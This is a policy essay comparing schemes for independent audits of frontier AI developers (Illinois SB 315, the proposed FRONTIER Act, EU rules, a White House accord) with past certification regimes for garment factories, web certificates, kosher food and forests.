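METR could examine Anthropic only because Anthropic agreed. In July 2026 the governor of Illinois signed SB 315, which will soon take part of that choice away from developers. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first American law to require outside audits of large AI developers. A more demanding bill is before Congress, and six companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors by the end of the year.

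### Yearly audits in Illinois

The Illinois law applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. From January 2028, each company must hire an auditor every year to check whether it has "substantially complied" with the law. One of the law's main requirements is that each company publish and follow a safety framework, a document that explains how the company tests for catastrophic risks and what it does about them. Much of the audit therefore checks whether the company followed its own framework.

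California and New York have similar laws on frameworks, but they only require a developer to describe how it uses outside assessors. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the audit as part of a wider shift from making companies document how they manage risk to making them show that their processes work as intended.

The developer picks and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the developer can still hire a more agreeable auditor the following year. The auditor must also have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts on the safety of frontier models. This requirement is fairly easy to meet, since a firm could rely on consultants it hired for an earlier job. Even so, Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify at first. Financial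 auditors may not understand AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the independence the law requires.

An auditor is entitled to all the material it reasonably needs, without redactions. But the developer may require the auditor to read it on company premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These limits make sense for information that a thief or rival would want. They would also make it hard for an auditor to defend a finding the developer disputes, because the evidence would stay with the developer.

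Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

A bad report carries no automatic penalty. The attorney general would have to sue the developer, and could use the report to help find violations of the law. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $3 million fine is 0.6% of annual revenue for a company at the revenue threshold, and 0.006% for one with $50 billion in revenue. The largest developers may worry more about the published report than about the fine.

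*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers consider a trial audit before the law requires a real one. A trial would help a careless company find its mistakes and show it how strict an auditor is before it commits to that auditor.

### Compliance and adequacy

Suppose two developers test how often their models help a novice with a dangerous step in making a biological weapon. The first promises not to release a model that helps in more than 10% of attempts, then releases one that helps in 12%. The second sets its limit at 50% and releases a model that helps in 40%. An auditor who checks only compliance with these limits has to fail the first company and pass the second, although the second company's model would help an attacker far more often.

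Judging adequacy means asking whether 50% was a sensible limit, whether the test measures the danger, and whether the safeguards are good enough for what the model can do. Daniel King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the federal bill, compares the two jobs to grading an essay. A professor can see at a glance that a student has answered the question, but needs much longer to judge whether the argument is sound.

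Even compliance can be hard to audit. The auditors who checked the implant maker PIP for compliance missed its fraud. But two competent auditors would usually agree on whether a company has complied, and a second auditor can check the first one's work. Adequacy has no such standard yet, so two honest experts could read the same evidence and disagree about whether a 10% limit is safe.

Compliance audits can also discourage ambitious promises, because a developer with a vague framework is less likely to break it. In Illinois, a developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the change and its reasons. The first company in the example might therefore be able to raise its limit to 15%, release the model and explain the change a few weeks later. Readers could at least see that the limit had changed, which they can't do when a company keeps its rules private.

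### The FRONTIER Act's two tiers

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives as H.R. 9925, would require both kinds of audit. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the bill came out of a broader draft called the Great American AI Act. It has sponsors from both parties, and *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) lists five original cosponsors. The bill went to two House committees. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

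The compliance audit would apply to "large" developers, defined as those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years. Once a year, an auditor chosen by the developer would check whether the developer had followed its own framework. The rules on fees, financial interests and access closely match those in Illinois. They don't stop the auditor from selling the developer other services, limit how many years it can audit the same developer, or make its staff wait before taking a job with the developer.

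The fines are much heavier than in Illinois, up to $1 million per violation per day. A developer that ignored its framework for a month could owe about $30 million for that one violation. The Commerce Department would also set minimum requirements for frameworks, making it harder for a developer to pass by promising very little.

"Very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would face a second assessment in addition to the compliance audit. They would have to hire an IVO licensed by the department to judge whether their framework, management and safeguards are adequate, including for models they use only internally.

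The bill defines "adequate" as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Under this definition, a small disagreement about a probability can change whether a model passes. Suppose an IVO expects a model to bring $300 billion in benefits and thinks it could cause a $20 trillion catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe is 1%, the expected loss is $200 billion and the model passes, but at 2% the expected loss is $400 billion and it fails. No existing test can reliably distinguish between these two probabilities. The calculation also doesn't account for who gains and who loses, since most of the benefits might go to customers and shareholders while the catastrophe would hit everyone.

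The bill leaves the methods to the IVOs. Each applicant would submit a plan with its own benchmarks and techniques, and the department would license only applicants whose plans it found adequate in every part. King considers this flexibility the bill's main strength, because technical standards written into a statute would soon be out of date. But the flexibility would also let developers compare the approved plans and hire the IVO whose methods suit them best, much as shipowners choose a classification society.

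Some of the bill's reporting rules are stronger than anything METR had at Anthropic. The IVO would report at least every six months and send each report to the department and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't ask for changes first. The IVO would have to describe in the report any material limit on its access. The developer could impose only security rules narrowly tailored to protect its secrets, and the IVO would keep the supporting evidence for at least five years. If new information invalidated an earlier favourable finding, the IVO would have seven days to say so. The developer would publish a summary and a redacted report, and state or federal officials could challenge redactions they thought too broad.

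After a bad report, the developer would have 14 days to tell the IVO what it had done or meant to do about the recommendations. The IVO would then give a signed opinion on whether that was enough. The bill doesn't require the developer to follow the recommendations, but the department could require corrections by regulation. If the IVO found an imminent risk of catastrophe, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's release, its internal use or its development. The bill's immunity clause would still protect the IVO from nearly all lawsuits by victims.

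Some critics of the first draft now view the new bill more favorably. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states had objected to the first draft's limits on state AI laws, and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI had called it "net-negative as written". The new bill would override new state rules on a narrower set of subjects, including frontier audits and incident reports, and Bullock called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", according to King.

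King himself sees two gaps. First, a start-up that had spent far more than $10 billion but earned little revenue would avoid both audits, because they apply only to companies that meet both the spending and revenue thresholds. Second, the department could raise the computing threshold for a frontier model but not lower it, so a developer that found a more efficient way to train dangerous models might fall outside the law.

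### Lists of approved auditors

In September 2026, California's governor signed two bills that focus more on who may do the checking. SB 813 provides for designated IVOs, and AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors. The registry can expose invented credentials, but what else it can do depends on what auditors must show to be listed and how readily the state removes them.

Virginia's HB 797 and two bills pending in New York, S10373 and A11636, also concern outside assessment of AI. New York's existing law on frontier developers, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027 and does not require audits.

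A developer could end up with several overlapping audits. Illinois has prepared for this by letting a developer comply with a federal law or guidance document instead of the state's own requirements, if the state's agency finds the federal standards substantially equivalent. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, the federal audit might therefore replace the Illinois one.

### Notified bodies and outside evaluators in Europe

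The European Union's AI Act gives outside examiners more power than any of the American measures, but mostly over products those measures don't cover. These examiners, called notified bodies, are certifiers that national authorities have approved to check products against EU law. TÜV Rheinland was acting as one when it certified PIP's implants. Notified bodies will examine AI in products that already need an outside check, such as many medical devices. They will also examine some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features. If the notified body refuses a certificate, the maker can't legally sell the product in the EU.

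For most other high-risk uses under the act, including software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan, the provider assesses its own system. Where the act requires a notified body, the provider normally chooses and pays it. The body can demand the training and test data and, if other methods aren't enough, access to the model. The rules for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

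Frontier models come under a separate part of the act, which has applied since August 2025. Developers of models that could pose systemic risks have to evaluate and reduce those risks, and most of the leading ones have signed the voluntary code of practice that explains how. A developer that follows the code gives evaluators free access and has qualified outsiders test the model for each systemic risk. It may skip the outside testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the developer searched early and found nobody suitable. The second exception is understandable because there are so few evaluators, but it gives developers little reason to search hard.

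These outside evaluators examine the model, while an Illinois auditor examines the company. Their findings go into the developer's report to the European Commission's AI Office, which decides whether the developer has done enough. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Meta refused to sign the code but must still satisfy the law in some other way.

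### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a safety accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. The company monitors its models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls, and an independent board committee oversees all of this and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

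The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord's text leaves room for later laws. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that the government's AI task force may also let the industry set up its own standards body.

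The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies and the task force agreed on those listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it aims to hold a first meeting of the board committee to review compliance.

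The auditors will start work a month before the standards they audit against are due. A good auditor could use that month to point out weaknesses in the drafts. But an auditor that helps write the standards will later be checking its own work, and the company still has the final say over what the standards contain.

The auditors have no set date to finish, and Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that companies face no penalty for missing the 31 December deadline. A company could keep its promise by signing a contract that day for a narrow audit that ends in 2028.

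The accord also doesn't define a qualified auditor or what makes one independent. Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, warns that two developers could both meet the commitment with assessments of very different rigour. One might use the firm that designed its controls as its auditor, or leave the largest risks out of the audit. Customers could easily mistake the result for approval of the whole system. Desai wants minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of their business ties and an outside review of their work.

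The accord still gives safety staff a promise they can quote when they ask their employer for an auditor. It also covers Meta and xAI, which outside evaluators have examined less often than OpenAI and Anthropic. The accord's value will depend largely on whether the companies name their auditors and publish the audit findings.

The table compares the accord with the American audit rules.

| | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act: compliance audit | FRONTIER Act: IVO assessment | White House accord |
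|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law; audits from 2028 | Bill | Bill | Voluntary pledge |
| Who must have one | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending in three years | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending in three years | The six signatories |
| Checked against | The law, including the developer's own framework | The developer's own framework | Whether benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | The developer's own controls |
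| Who picks and pays | Developer; fee can't depend on the result | Developer; fee can't depend on the result | Developer, from licensed IVOs | Developer |
| Independence | No financial interest in each other | No financial interest in each other | Commerce Department must find the IVO independent of the industry | Required but not defined |
| Access | All that is reasonably necessary; limits on notes and copying allowed | All that is reasonably necessary; limits on notes and copying allowed | All that is reasonably necessary; report must describe material limits | Not specified |
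| Publication | Summary and redacted report | Summary and redacted report | Summary and redacted report, at least twice a year | Report to a board committee |
| After a bad report | Attorney general can sue; fines up to $3 million | Fines up to $1 million a day per violation | Developer must respond; government can suspend a model if catastrophe is imminent | Board committee should ensure repairs |

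### Should the assessors be private at all?

Under all four sets of American rules in the table, the developer chooses its examiner. King thinks a market of licensed IVOs would attract former AI company engineers, insurance experts and staff from government institutes. He expects that developers would avoid IVOs that charged more or were known to be slow or incompetent, and that the threat of losing their licences would keep IVOs rigorous.

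A developer has reasons to avoid a slow or expensive IVO, and strict testing takes time and money. Competition for the same kind of customer made New York's garages more lenient. The licence would have to counteract that pressure almost by itself. The department would also find it difficult to conclude that an IVO is independent of the industry if the IVO's best staff had recently left an AI company and still owned shares in it.

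The market might be too small for much competition anyway. If five developers met the threshold and each needed two reports a year, the country would need ten regular reports a year. With three IVOs sharing that work, an IVO could lose more than half its work by losing one developer. Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether there are enough IVOs and how independent they are.

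The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a different proposal, suggests that with only about five frontier companies, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those from a private industry built from scratch. A public assessor wouldn't need to win clients, but it would need enough staff to keep up with every release, and people who distrust the government would have little reason to believe its verdicts. King would rather have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal testing office, develop methods that private assessors could share. An earlier draft of the bill would have given the office $100 million a year.

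One provision of the FRONTIER Act could make private assessors more careful. It would let the department order a new assessment at any time to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings. Similar repeat checks helped make Gujarat's auditors honest. But the bill doesn't require these checks, so an official who wanted to avoid a dispute with a large developer could choose not to order any.

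## Has certification worked where neither firms nor the state were trusted?

The FRONTIER Act would let federal officials decide whether to double-check private assessors. In Pakistan and Bangladesh, officials seldom enforced factory safety laws, and Western clothing brands had obvious reasons to overlook problems at cheap suppliers. The brands therefore pointed to private audits as proof that the factories were safe.

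### Two disasters in audited factories

On 11 September 2012, a fire at Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, killed more than 250 people. Three weeks earlier, the factory had received a certificate under SA8000, a standard for working conditions, including health and safety. The *Time Line of the Ali Enterprises Case*, compiled by the Clean Clothes Campaign, a network of labour groups, reports that the building had no fire alarms, an illegal wooden mezzanine, grids over the windows and two permanently locked exits on the second floor.

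The certificate came from RINA, the Italian company that had also certified the tanker Erika. According to the timeline, RINA never visited the factory. It subcontracted the inspection to RI&CA, a local firm that the standard's accreditation body had not accredited. RINA replied that the factory had met the standard at the time of the audit, about two months before the fire. But survivors said managers had threatened to dismiss them if they told auditors the truth, and one worker told the Clean Clothes Campaign that fire extinguishers appeared only on the days auditors came.

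The auditors could have found a warning sign without the workers' help by comparing the number of people working in the factory with the number registered as employees. Police estimated that 1,293 people were in the building when the fire started, but the factory had registered only 268 employees with the social security institution. At the implant maker PIP, a similar comparison using purchasing records would have given an auditor a reason to look harder.

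In 2020 a Karachi court treated the fire as arson and sentenced two men to death, while the factory's owners received no sentence, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Verdict Ali Enterprise factory fire ignores systemic safety failures*. Arson would not explain why so many people couldn't get out. RINA later took part in mediation over payments to the families but refused to sign the resulting agreement, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit*.

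In April 2013 Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, collapsed and killed 1,134 people, most of them garment workers. TÜV Rheinland, PIP's certifier, had audited a factory in the building a few months earlier. *More for show than safety*, by ECCHR, a Berlin legal group that filed complaints over the audit, says TÜV's report called the quality of the construction good, although TÜV had not been hired to assess the structure. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Figleaf for Fashion* says another large certifier, Bureau Veritas, missed obvious building violations when it audited a second factory there.

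A member of a buyers' initiative had ordered TÜV's audit, so letting the buyer choose the auditor did not protect the workers. Nobody had asked an engineer to check whether the columns could carry the building. Cracks appeared the day before the collapse. A bank on a lower floor kept its staff at home, but factory managers ordered the garment workers back inside.

### The Bangladesh Accord

Unions and labour groups had already drafted a stricter system. The clothing company Gap negotiated over it during 2011, then announced in October 2012 that it would keep its own monitoring, according to the Clean Clothes Campaign. Only two companies had signed by the time Rana Plaza collapsed. Within weeks about 40 had joined a new version, and by July 2015 there were 220, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*.

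The *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) was a five-year contract between the brands and the unions. Each brand paid according to how much clothing it bought from Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year. A steering committee hired the chief safety inspector. Unions and companies each had up to three seats on it, and the International Labour Organization, a UN agency, supplied a neutral chair. The committee could not interfere with inspections or reports unless there was clear evidence of misconduct or incompetence.

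The inspector had two weeks to send a report to the factory, the brands and the workers' representatives, and at most six weeks to publish it. The brands then had to make the factory carry out repairs by fixed dates. They also had to help it afford the repairs, through commercial terms, loans or other funding. If a factory closed for repairs, the brands had to make it keep paying its workers for up to six months. Workers could refuse to enter a building they reasonably thought unsafe. That right might have saved many lives at Rana Plaza.

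A factory that refused to cooperate would first get warnings and then lose the business of every brand in the Accord. Suppose a factory earns $1 million a year from five equal buyers and needs $300,000 of repairs. If one buyer threatens to leave, the factory risks losing $200,000 a year and may find a replacement. If all five threaten to leave together, it risks losing all $1 million, and most of the obvious replacements have also signed the Accord.

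The contract also bound the brands. If a union accused a brand of breaking it, the committee had 21 days to decide, and either side could appeal to binding arbitration. Courts in the brand's home country could enforce the arbitrators' decision. Unions brought two such cases, and in January 2018 one brand settled for $2.3 million, most of which went toward repairing its suppliers' factories.

By the time a local body took over in 2020, the Accord's engineers had carried out more than 38,000 inspections at over 1,600 factories. Factories had corrected more than 90% of the hazards found in the first round, and well over 100 had lost the right to supply Accord brands. These are the Accord's own figures, but outsiders could check them against the published reports on each factory. Five years after the collapse, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights also concluded that safety had improved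 overall.

The Accord's share of the improvement is less certain because several reforms happened at once. In *The Effect of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers*, Bossavie, Cho and Heath (2020) studied the reforms' combined effect and found that working conditions improved, but women's wages rose at first and then fell in the longer run. Some workers may therefore have paid for safer factories through lower wages, although the Accord was supposed to make brands share the expense.

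The best experiment comes from the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, a rival group of mostly North American companies, including Walmart. Boudreau (2023), in *Multinational enforcement of labor law*, worked with the Alliance at 84 factories. A random half faced early enforcement of a law requiring joint safety committees of workers and managers. Compared with the others, those factories' scores on a safety index rose by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share of workers seeking care at factory clinics fell by 15–16%. Wages and employment didn't suffer. But badly managed factories did not improve, and by the final visit the difference in safety was no longer statistically significant.

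Boudreau tested committees, not inspections backed by the threat of losing all major customers. Amengual and Distelhorst, whose study Boudreau cites, looked at that kind of threat among Gap's suppliers and found that factories with a failing audit grade improved when the grade came with a threat of fewer orders.

The Accord was meant to work around a weak state, but it still operated on that state's territory. After a factory owner went to court, Bangladeshi judges ordered the Accord to close its Dhaka office by the end of November 2018. The order was postponed, and in 2019 the Accord agreed to hand over its inspections. The RMG (ready-made garment) Sustainability Council took over in June 2020. Brands, unions and factory owners hold equal shares of the seats on its board, so the owners gained a say in the inspection of their own factories. The brands' contracts with the unions survived because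 foreign courts could enforce them. By September 2026, 300 brands had signed the current international agreement.

### Who vouches for a website

When someone opens a bank's website, the browser has to check that it has reached the bank and not an impostor. It does this by verifying a digital certificate, which a company called a certificate authority issues after checking that the applicant controls the web address. Website owners choose the authority and usually pay it, although a nonprofit, Let's Encrypt, has issued free certificates since 2015.

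Any authority that a browser trusts can issue a certificate for almost any website, so a bank is at risk from careless authorities even if it chooses a careful one for itself.

A break-in at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, showed how dangerous this was. *Black Tulip* (2012), the security firm Fox-IT's report on its investigation, dates the first intrusion to 17 June 2011. The intruder reached all eight servers that managed certificates and issued at least 531 false certificates. DigiNotar noticed in July and revoked those it knew about, but missed one for Google's addresses. Somebody used that certificate to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. A Gmail user in Iran helped expose the attack in late August by reporting a browser warning.

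PricewaterhouseCoopers had certified that DigiNotar's management system met European standards. The Dutch telecoms regulator later found that DigiNotar had broken Dutch law and quite a few points of one of those standards, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *DigiNotar looses their accreditation for qualified certificates*. The Dutch state, which used DigiNotar's certificates for its own online services, had not been careful either. The Dutch Safety Board's *Investigation Diginotar* called for a strong improvement in the government's digital safety.

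DigiNotar's certificate business collapsed when browser makers stopped trusting its certificates. Visitors to its customers' websites then saw security warnings, so the company could no longer sell certificates. IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* describes the business as finished within days. A Dutch court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September 2011.

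Google engineers then developed public logs of certificates, called Certificate Transparency. Cryptography makes it possible to detect if a log's operator deletes or changes an old entry. Since 2018, Chrome has rejected new certificates that lack proof of submission to such logs. A bank can now search the logs for certificates in its name that it never requested. The logs can't stop an authority from making mistakes, but they make them much harder to hide.

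In 2015 Google used the logs to find that Symantec, one of the largest authorities, had issued certificates for Google's addresses without permission. In January 2017 a post on a public forum drew attention to more questionable certificates. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) says that Symantec had let other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight and had known for some time about security weaknesses at those organisations.

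Symantec was too large to drop overnight, since by Google's count it had issued more than 30% of valid certificates in 2015. Chrome withdrew trust in stages during 2018, starting with the oldest certificates, and website owners had months to switch. Symantec sold the business to a competitor, DigiCert. Accreditors rarely expel large certifiers, and one reason may be the trouble it causes their clients. That reason is much weaker if clients get time to switch, as they did under Chrome's timetable.

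In November 2024, Chrome stopped trusting new certificates from the certificate authority Entrust. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cites six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve, documented in Entrust's own public incident reports. Google's policy requires an authority to offer users more value than risk, so Google did not have to prove that a hacker had broken in or that anyone had been harmed. In 2025 Google announced that Chrome would also stop trusting new certificates from two smaller authorities, Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock.

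This power worries some people because so few companies hold it. Google makes the most widely used browser and also runs a certificate authority, so it helps decide which of its competitors can stay in business. However, the evidence behind such decisions is public, and Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* describes the Symantec decision as a consensus among browser makers. Browser makers have also resisted a government. In 2019 Google, Mozilla and Apple blocked a certificate that Kazakhstan had told its citizens to install, because it would have let the state read their encrypted traffic.

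### Kosher food and its rival certifiers

Shoppers usually can't tell by looking or tasting whether food is kosher, meaning that it follows Jewish dietary law. In *Kosher* (2013), the law professor Timothy Lytton describes how the American kosher meat trade was notorious in the early 20th century for fraud, price-fixing and murder. Government inspectors had little success in stopping this. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down New York's kosher labelling law because it involved the state in deciding a religious question.

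Private agencies had solved much of the problem by then. More than 300 now certify kosher food in the United States, and food companies choose and pay them. The agencies compete largely by being strict, whereas similar competition made New York's garages lenient.

Lytton's explanation starts with the religious Jews who watch the agencies closely, though they are only about 8% of the 12 million Americans who buy kosher food because it is kosher. They report suspicious labels, and a specialist magazine publishes warnings. Very observant buyers will reject a lenient mark, but a food company with a strict mark can sell to them and to less observant buyers. The company will therefore want a strict mark if the additional cost is less than the profit from the observant buyers.

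The agencies also depend on one another. A biscuit may contain flavouring certified by one agency and oil certified by another. If the biscuit's agency distrusts the oil's agency, it can refuse the oil, which gives the oil company a reason to change agencies. A mistake about one ingredient can affect hundreds of products, so rival agencies have a reason to share warnings. The large agencies also have so many clients that they can afford to lose almost any one of them.

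Kosher certification does not prevent all fraud. In 2013 a private investigator filmed suspicious deliveries at a kosher meat shop in Los Angeles while its supervisor was away, and the certifier withdrew its approval just before Passover. A certificate also covers only what buyers have agreed matters. Agriprocessors, a large slaughterhouse in Iowa, was certified kosher when immigration agents raided it in 2008, and accusations of serious worker abuse followed.

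Kosher rules are old and detailed, and most certifiers share the beliefs of their strictest customers. AI has no comparable set of rules. Some cautious businesses might insist on a strict AI certificate, but a developer could lose 8% of its customers and still profit if skipping the tests let it release a model months earlier.

### Why forest certificates achieve less

After governments failed to agree on a binding forest treaty in 1992, environmental groups, timber companies and others founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC). Its environmental, social and business members each hold a third of the votes. Forest companies choose and pay the auditors, who check logging against the FSC's standards and publish summaries of their reports.

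The measured effects of forest certification vary. Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter (2018) compared certified and similar uncertified forests in Mexico and detected no effect on deforestation. In Indonesia, Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak (2015) found that certification reduced deforestation by about five percentage points between 2000 and 2008. Zwerts and colleagues (2024) used cameras in 14 logging areas in Gabon and the Republic of Congo and recorded mammals 1.5 times as often in certified areas as in uncertified ones. The difference was largest for big animals such as elephants, probably because certified companies close old logging roads and control hunting. None of these studies assigned certificates at random, so the differences might arise partly because better-run companies chose certification.

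The FSC shares power widely but struggles to force companies out of the market. In 1999, forest owners in Europe set up a rival scheme, now called PEFC, which covers a larger area. A company that finds the FSC too strict can join PEFC or sell to buyers who don't ask for a label. Most shoppers can't tell the two schemes apart. Some retailers prefer FSC wood, but they can't shut a logging company out of the market the way browser makers shut out DigiNotar.

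### Who could refuse an uncertified AI system

In the stronger cases, someone can refuse uncertified products without too much hardship, outsiders can see enough evidence to challenge a certificate, and the people at risk, or others with similar interests, have a say in the rules. None of these systems was fully independent of the state. Unions could enforce the Accord in brands' home courts, and kosher agencies can sue companies that misuse their marks. But a court that enforces a contract doesn't have to decide what counts as safe or kosher, so people who distrust regulators may find the court's role easier to accept.

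Cloud providers are the closest equivalent to browsers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out the computers that run many AI models and sell access to models from other companies. They could refuse to host models that lack a certificate. But Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Google sells its own models. A cloud provider would lose revenue if it dropped a leading model, while Chrome's users lost very little when websites replaced their Entrust certificates. Anyone with suitable computers can also run a model whose weights are public.

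Large customers could copy the clothing brands. A bank that provides 1% of a developer's revenue has little leverage alone, but 20 such banks could sign a contract not to buy uncertified models and to go to arbitration if one of them broke it. They would have to be careful about competition law, because an excluded developer might sue, as Hydrolevel did. A published test open to every developer would be easier to defend than a private list of approved companies. Such demand looks weak at present. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* reports that panelists at its February 2026 workshop thought industry demand for independent assurance was not yet strong enough, and that venture capital investors were hesitant. This is notable because Fathom promotes such a market.

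Insurers could refuse cover, but only for harm they would otherwise have to pay for. Investors could make certification a condition of new funding, but they gain from fast growth and can't lose more than they put in, even if other people lose far more. Foreign regulators could close a large market to an uncertified model, which would help people who distrust their own government more than a foreign one, but they may also want to protect their own countries' companies.

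Unions have less presence in AI than in clothing, but they can still bargain over how employers use AI, as the Writers Guild of America did in its 2023 contract with film and television studios. Garment workers could see that an exit was locked, but most people whom a dangerous AI model could harm can't see what its developer is doing. The developer's staff can, so a certifier should give them a confidential way to report problems, as the Accord did for factory workers. Many staff also own shares in their employer, so they can't be the public's only representatives. Patient groups, consumer groups or unions could hold seats on a certifier's board, with money to hire their own experts.

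Public logs would be the easiest part to copy. Each entry could name the model version, certifier, tests and date, and the log could include refusals as well as passes. Customers could then see whether other certifiers had turned a developer down before one approved it. As with websites, somebody would still have to read the log and act on it.

### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) argues that governments should create the power of refusal by law. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which such a system would regulate. They first proposed the idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), and the licensed IVOs in current American bills are a version of it.

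As with IVOs, a government would set the outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators whose methods achieved it. Every car company would have to hire one, but could choose which and switch between them. The regulators would compete on cost and convenience but, in theory, not on safety, because any that missed the government's target could lose its licence.

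Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed requirements for AI, and that when governments leave the details to industry standards bodies, unelected people make political choices. Under their proposal, elected governments would make those choices, and private companies would have a commercial reason to invent better ways of testing and monitoring AI.

The government would still set the outcomes and issue and revoke the licences, and people who don't trust it to judge AI companies may not trust it to judge the private regulators either. It could license lenient regulators to please industry or remove strict ones that embarrassed it. It could also set political outcomes. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese technical standard under which a model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it is not supposed to answer, and Chinese law requires AI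 services to uphold "core socialist values". A private regulator that measured this refusal rate accurately could be helping to enforce censorship.

Hadfield and Clark accept much of this. They write that the model "cannot fix a lack of political will", and cite the credit rating agencies and Boeing as failures of oversight. They reply that the government's job would become easier. It might have to supervise five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 companies, and could compare their results. Private regulators would have a reason to report competitors that cheated. Some of the cost would also move from public budgets to company fees.

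This is a good answer for fields with many companies and frequent, measurable failures, but it helps much less with frontier AI. If five developers hired three private regulators, the government would have almost as many organisations to watch as if it oversaw the developers itself, and Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that competition may fail when there are so few companies. Officials also can't wait for enough catastrophes to calculate a rate. For biological weapons, Hadfield and Clark suggest that a group of experts decide whether a testing company's work justifies "high confidence" that a model is not vulnerable to misuse. That would again require trusting the government's choice of experts.

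Even defining an outcome can take years. In 2022, Congress passed a law on reporting serious cyberattacks, but in June 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology noted that there was still no settled definition of which incidents companies had to report.

The more promising response to distrust is for several governments to license the same private regulator. In Hadfield and Clark's example, seven private regulators check whether facial recognition systems treat different groups equally. Some examine the training data, others run statistical tests on the results, and one uses panels of people, like juries. Each country licenses the regulators it trusts, and a company picks one licensed in the countries where it wants to sell. If one government cancelled a licence for political reasons, the regulator could stay in business elsewhere, and buyers could see that other governments still trusted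 it. But it would lose its clients in the first country, so a government as important to AI as the US government would keep considerable power over it.
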